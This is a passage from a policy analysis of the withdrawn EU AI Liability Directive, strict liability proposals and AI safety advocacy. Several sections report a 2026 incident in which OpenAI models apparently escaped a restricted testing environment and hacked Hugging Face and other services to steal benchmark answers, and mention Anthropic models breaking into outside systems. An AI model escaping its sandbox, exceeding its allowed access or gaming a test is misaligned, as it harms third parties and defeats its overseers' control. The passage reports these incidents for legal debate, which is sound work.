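The AILD's opponents could also point to the two laws that had passed. In a joint statement of January 2025, MedTech Europe (2025) and other industry associations said there was no evidence of a clear legal gap, and that the Parliament's research service had confirmed this. But by their own account, the research service had found the Commission's impact assessment unclear about how the AILD and the PLD fitted together. That is a fair criticism of the Commission's preparation, but it does not confirm that no gap exists. In *Industry calls for the withdrawal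 of the AI Liability Directive*, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) relied on the "recently passed" PLD.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, called the claim that the directive overlapped with the other two laws "wrong, misinformed or manipulative" in The Parliament Magazine's *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*. He was right that there was a gap, but explaining how the three laws differ is harder than saying "we already have two laws".

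The industry statement also objected that most of the related laws had yet to take effect, so nobody could assess their combined impact. IMCO's draft opinion likewise recommended collecting data on the AI Act and the PLD first. The third law in a set can therefore seem unnecessary, since the others already exist, and also premature if they have not yet taken effect.

### How other proposals fared

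The PLD had an advantage over the AILD because it updated an existing law. The 1985 directive already prevented member states from adopting their own product liability rules on the matters it covered, so if they wanted clear rules for software, they needed the EU to act. Without the AILD, each government kept its own fault-based liability law, and several preferred that. The PLD also dealt with familiar harms, such as broken bones, under a system that courts had used for decades.

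Having an existing law to replace did not guarantee that a proposal would pass, though. In 2017 the Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation, which would have replaced a 2002 directive and complemented the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, with rules on cookies and confidential communications. The Commission wanted both laws to apply from May 2018. The GDPR did, but governments took until 2021 to agree on a position on the ePrivacy Regulation. Talks with Parliament then stalled, and the Commission put the proposal on the same withdrawal list as the AILD. In both cases, the urgency faded once the main law had passed.

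The patents bill was not a companion law. According to ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision*, Parliament had overwhelmingly supported the bill, but it was making no progress in the Council. Like the AILD, it came from the previous Commission, met resistance from governments and remained unfinished when priorities changed. These similarities probably mattered more than any formal link to another law.

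Putting liability inside the main law does not guarantee that it will survive. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to address human-rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. Its original text included an EU-wide rule making them liable to people harmed by a negligent or intentional breach. The rule passed with the rest of the directive, but in February 2025, two weeks after listing the AILD for withdrawal, the Commission proposed deleting the rule. Parliament and the Council agreed in December, so victims again depend on national law.

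Embedding the liability rule therefore helped it become law but did not protect it for long. Removing it required a new proposal and majorities in both institutions, which was harder than what the AILD's opponents had to do. In the political climate of 2025, the rule's opponents still succeeded within a year.

### Would another design have satisfied governments?

Critics of the AILD who wanted stronger rules offered several replacements. The Parliament's impact study of September 2024 recommended a regulation on liability for software in general, combining fault-based and strict liability and covering general-purpose AI. This would have answered France's complaint that the AILD left out the most powerful models. It would also have ended arguments about whether a program counts as AI. Frattone notes that simpler software can cause serious harm and be just as hard to investigate. The regulation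 would not have solved the Dutch vacuum cleaner problem. Because a regulation applies directly, any rules on evidence would also have interfered more with national procedure, which Finland, Austria and Lithuania were already defending against a directive.

Two weeks after the Commission's announcement, Voss's adviser Kai Zenner proposed an AI liability regulation in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025), a commentary for the Brussels think tank CEPS. The regulation would have fully harmonised the rules and eased the victim's burden of proof further for riskier systems. Strict liability would always have applied to AI systems that the AI Act prohibits. Victims, including companies, could have claimed for discrimination, violations of personality rights and damage to professional property. Firms further up the supply chain would also have been liable, so that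 the insurer or its vendor would not pay alone for a fault in someone else's language model. In a later article for Simmons & Simmons, Zenner added a presumption that the firms involved share the cost equally and a ban on unfair contract terms.

Zenner's design fits Voss's argument about 27 legal systems much better than the AILD did, and Latvia had asked for strict liability for prohibited systems. But the design would have strengthened most of the Council's objections. Belgium had asked why victims of low-risk systems deserved less help, and the design would have kept that difference. Full harmonisation would also have threatened national rules that are more generous to victims, which worried Czechia. The design would also have kept the AILD's dependence on the AI Act, because it used the Act's risk categories.

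In a July 2025 study for JURI, Bertolini called strict liability for high-risk systems the "optimal solution", as Nannini reports. It is the simplest of the three. Claimants would still have to show that the system caused the harm, but they would not need training records to prove carelessness, which removes much of the need for the disclosure procedure that governments disliked. Liability also would not depend on a breach of an AI Act duty. Frattone doubts that strict liability is proportionate for every user of a high-risk system, including non-experts. France would presumably still have said that its own law and the PLD were enough.

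Belgium's suggestion to put special AI rules into the Product Liability Directive might have had a better chance, because governments wanted to pass that directive anyway and the rules would not have needed a separate law. But Belgium made the suggestion in autumn 2024, months after Parliament and the Council had settled the directive's text.

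## Should AI safety advocates pursue liability rules alongside the AI Act?

AI safety advocates have good reasons to pursue liability rules as a supplement to the AI Act, but they should not expect lawsuits to prevent a catastrophe. Liability works best when an accident harms identifiable people and the responsible firm can afford to compensate them. The accidents that worry safety advocates most are too large for any firm to pay for, and the AILD would have done almost nothing about them.

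### What liability could add

An AI Act fine does not compensate the rejected job applicant, which is reason enough for consumer groups to want liability rules. Safety advocates care more about how the prospect of owing her damages would change the vendor's behaviour.

Suppose the vendor has met every AI Act duty for its recruitment tool. A further round of bias tests would cost €200,000 and prevent €500,000 of expected harm to applicants. No regulator can fine the vendor for skipping the tests, so it saves the money. If the vendor had to pay for all the harm its tool caused, it would run the tests.

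Liability can also apply to harms that lawmakers did not foresee, because it does not depend on a list of dangerous uses. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that it was unclear whether the EU could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A court hearing a claim for damages would not have to ask whether the model was on the market. Under ordinary fault rules, however, the victim would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, which is why safety advocates have mostly asked for strict liability.

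### The requests for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022) made the most detailed request to the EU. FLI, a nonprofit whose 2023 open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments, wanted strict liability for high-risk systems and for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. For all other AI, it wanted operators to have to prove that they were not at fault. FLI argued that judges know less than developers about which precautions are reasonable, and that judges would not have to decide this under strict liability. It also wanted compensation for discrimination and for "societal harms" such as election interference.

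A year later, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) narrowed the institute's main request to general-purpose systems. It set the threshold at 10^23 computing operations in training, a hundredth of the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Providers of other high-risk systems would have had to disprove fault.

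Fernandez added that a fault rule does not discourage careful firms from doing more of a risky activity. A careful driver who drives twice as far will cause more accidents but pays for none of them under such a rule. Similarly, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution has no financial reason to hold back a model that remains dangerous. Fernandez also objected to contract terms in which the largest providers disclaim liability. Such terms could leave the recruitment vendor paying for a bias in someone else's language model, which it has no means of inspecting.

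Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a similar argument about American law. Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, he noted that a court hearing a car accident case asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the benefits of driving a heavy SUV justified the extra danger to other people. Weil expects judges to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether they used well-established safety techniques but not whether they should have built the system at all. Under strict liability, the company would pay for the harm whether or not it had been careful. In the magazine Noema, Weil compared building powerful AI systems that nobody understands to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

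In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that lawsuits work for concentrated harms such as a car crash, while a tax may be better for pollution, which harms many people a little. By that test, FLI's example of election interference is a poor candidate for lawsuits, since millions of voters would each have a tiny claim that they could hardly prove.

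### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of €1 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is €1 billion. But if the developer can pay at most €100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected liability is only €100 million. A €300 million safety measure that removes the risk would be worth its cost to society, but the developer would expect to lose money by adopting it. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because a court cannot collect money that the firm does not have, and in the most extreme case nobody would be left to sue.

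Weil proposes making the developer pay for the catastrophic risk when its system causes a smaller accident. Suppose the same release also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing an accident with €50 million in damage. The court could award the victims their €50 million and add €9 billion in punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond the harm it did. A 1-in-10 chance of paying €9 billion has an expected cost of €900 million. Adding the €100 million above brings the developer's expected cost to the full €1 billion. The developer would then have a reason to buy the safety measure, provided the court would recognise that the measure had removed the catastrophic risk and would leave out the punitive damages.

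The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have trouble applying it because it would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the court thought the risk was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would fall from €9 billion to €900 million, and each side could find an expert to support its preferred number. The €9 billion is also 180 times the victims' losses, while the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. This approach would be harder to try in Europe, because most continental legal systems treat damages as compensation and have no general rule for punitive awards. The remedy also relies on a smaller accident happening first, and a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage would not cause one.

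Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, so that developers pay for the risk in advance through their premiums. This could help with accidents that cause billions of euros in damage, and insurers would have their own reasons to inspect developers' precautions. But no insurer could pay out €1 trillion, and requiring insurance only up to a lower amount would leave any damage above it uninsured. FLI does not rely on liability for accidents this large. Fernandez wrote that safety requirements imposed in advance are "crucial" for avoiding catastrophic risks.

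The AILD had none of these features, and it left out the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. It would have offered little even after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A European company in Hugging Face's position could have used the directive, though not the PLD, but it could not have obtained a disclosure order, because those were only for high-risk systems. The presumption in Article 4 would have linked OpenAI's carelessness to what the agents did, but only after the claimant had done the harder job of proving the carelessness without a disclosure order. The withdrawal deprived safety advocates of a possible starting point for stronger rules, since the Commission had promised to reconsider strict liability later, but not of a protection against catastrophe.

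### Should advocates ask for less?

Some AI safety researchers think their colleagues should stop advocating for strict liability. While the AILD was still under negotiation, such critics put strict liability's chance of success below 15%. They cited economic and military competition, the lack of expert agreement about how dangerous advanced AI is, and the Commission's decision to reject strict liability. They advised advocates to back only proposals with a chance of success above 40%.

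They also thought strict liability would achieve less than its supporters hope. A claimant under product liability law has to prove a defect, which is often close to proving fault. They found the comparison with dynamite weak, because everyone agrees that dynamite is dangerous and has seen what it does. They preferred to turn good safety practices into defined legal duties and make the developer prove that it had fulfilled them, much as airlines must after an accident. They thought courts could handle the technical questions with expert help, as courts have in cases about chainsaw design and actuarial evidence.

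Defined duties would be easier for developers to follow and for governments to accept. They would also suit the AI Act, which already contains many. But they would not help much with small claims. Someone with €50,000 in losses can't afford to argue with a developer's experts about whether its tests were adequate, even if the developer formally has the burden of proof. Without strict liability, developers may in practice not be liable for claims of that size. Defined duties also have to exist before the accident, so they are least useful for the unforeseen harms that make liability attractive.

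The AILD's failure counts against the critics' political advice, but it does little to strengthen the case for strict liability. The AILD followed the spirit of their recommendation, a fault-based proposal that gave claimants some help with evidence, and governments still objected to it. That doesn't show that a stronger proposal would have passed, and an estimate below 15% for strict liability under the current Commission still looks reasonable. The 40% threshold is harder to defend. A 15% chance of a law that does ten times as much good is worth more than a 40% chance of a weak one, if a failed attempt doesn't set advocates back too much.

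The best argument against a large liability campaign now is that it would take time away from defending the AI Act. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. About 40 people work in its safety unit, according to Uuk's newsletter. The EU has already postponed the high-risk duties once. A small organisation that spends its Brussels meetings on liability has fewer left for requesting more AI Office staff or opposing another delay. An article in Lawfare calls the role of tort law "important, albeit subsidiary" and concludes that regulation is probably the better choice if one has to choose. Liability may be the more realistic option in the United States, which has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The EU already has the Act, and its documentation duties would supply much of the evidence in any future lawsuit,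 so defending it also helps claimants.

Strict liability could have side effects too. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) warned that it could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot recall it or control its use, so it might stop publishing. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to offer the finished service itself. Developers might also report fewer incidents if every report could lead to a lawsuit, unless the law requires them to report. These are reasons to limit strict liability to the most capable systems, as FLI came close to doing in 2023, although its threshold now looks low.

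### Who protested in April 2025

Most of the organisations that publicly defended liability rules after the Commission announced the withdrawal work on consumer protection or digital rights. BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) had six signatories: BEUC (which represents European consumer organisations), ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla. None of them works mainly on catastrophic risk. FLI did not sign, although it had written two position papers on the directive. There is little public evidence that any safety organisation campaigned against the withdrawal, though some may have lobbied in private.

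The signatories told the Commission that the AILD could be improved, and that any replacement should at least include liability without fault. They agreed with FLI on this point. Their examples of harm were discrimination by an insurer and a welfare office wrongly stopping someone's benefits because of a risk score. They complained that the PLD does not let victims sue the obvious defendant, the bank, insurer or public body that used the system.

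Safety advocates could join such a coalition, but they would have to settle some differences. The signatories cared most about suing the organisation that uses an AI system, whereas FLI wanted developers to bear more liability because they know more about their models. FLI also wanted the AILD to cover non-commercial open-source AI, which Mozilla, a developer of open-source software, might well resist. Still, consumer groups can name people AI has already harmed, and in 2024 both Czechia and DIGITALEUROPE pointed to a lack of such cases.

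### The agent incidents reopen the question

The Hugging Face breach gave supporters of liability a new example. Porcaro acknowledged that the damage was fairly benign, because the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. But OpenAI then disclosed that the agents had breached several other services. Porcaro argued that American courts should treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", the category that includes dynamite. The incident weakens the critics' objection that the danger is only hypothetical, though stealing test answers is far from catastrophic.

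Liability also has a practical limit, since someone has to be willing to sue. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for a way to hold companies accountable but said his own company would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California instead, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still legally unsettled, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

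US lawmakers quickly responded to the incidents with liability proposals. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they do not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The Trump administration, which opposes most new AI rules, argues that existing liability law will keep companies careful.

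Members of the European Parliament sent the Commission a written question calling for the AILD's revival, and the subject came up again in a plenary debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. The PLD covers exploding chargers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, she wants a liability act that goes further and covers the testing and development of AI. Such an act would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

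Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet, and that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Kokalari had helped lead Parliament's work on the omnibus that postponed part of that rulebook. Voss, from the same political group, took nearly the opposite view and proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before release, incident notification and liability, as Soares reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). Such a regime would suit catastrophic risk better than the AILD did, because inspectors could intervene before the damage exceeds what a firm can pay. It would also need the agreement of the United States and China, which would be much harder to get than agreement among the 27 governments involved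 in the AILD.

Benifei has kept to the argument about victims, telling Jahangir that fault and causation are especially hard to prove when AI systems make autonomous decisions. Uuk, FLI's head of European policy, said in the same programme that several MEPs see a gap in the law when large companies run experiments that harm people or European businesses. FLI has therefore rejoined the debate, though Uuk spoke first about enforcing the AI Act.

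Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Opponents will find it harder to call liability an attack on innovation if a leading developer supports some form of it. But a framework limited to cyberattacks would not help the job applicant, and a company with a large legal budget may cope with such a rule more easily than its smaller competitors.

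Some of the new interest concerns chatbots rather than agents. In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, Sergey Lagodinsky, who defended the AILD in 2025, called for rules on harm from conversations with chatbots, but conceded that this goes against the EU's deregulatory trend. Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, held a seminar on the subject in November, described in its *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). The group includes Svenja Hahn, who opposed the AILD. The seminar doesn't commit the group to legislating, but supporters of a new law would need votes from the liberals and at least part of the EPP.

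They would also need the Commission to propose it. The Commission does not appear to have published an answer to the written question by early December. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the October debate, said there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of early agreement. He added that the AI Act and the PLD already cover certain aspects of liability, and he did not promise a new proposal. A week before the debate, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen had said repeatedly that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.
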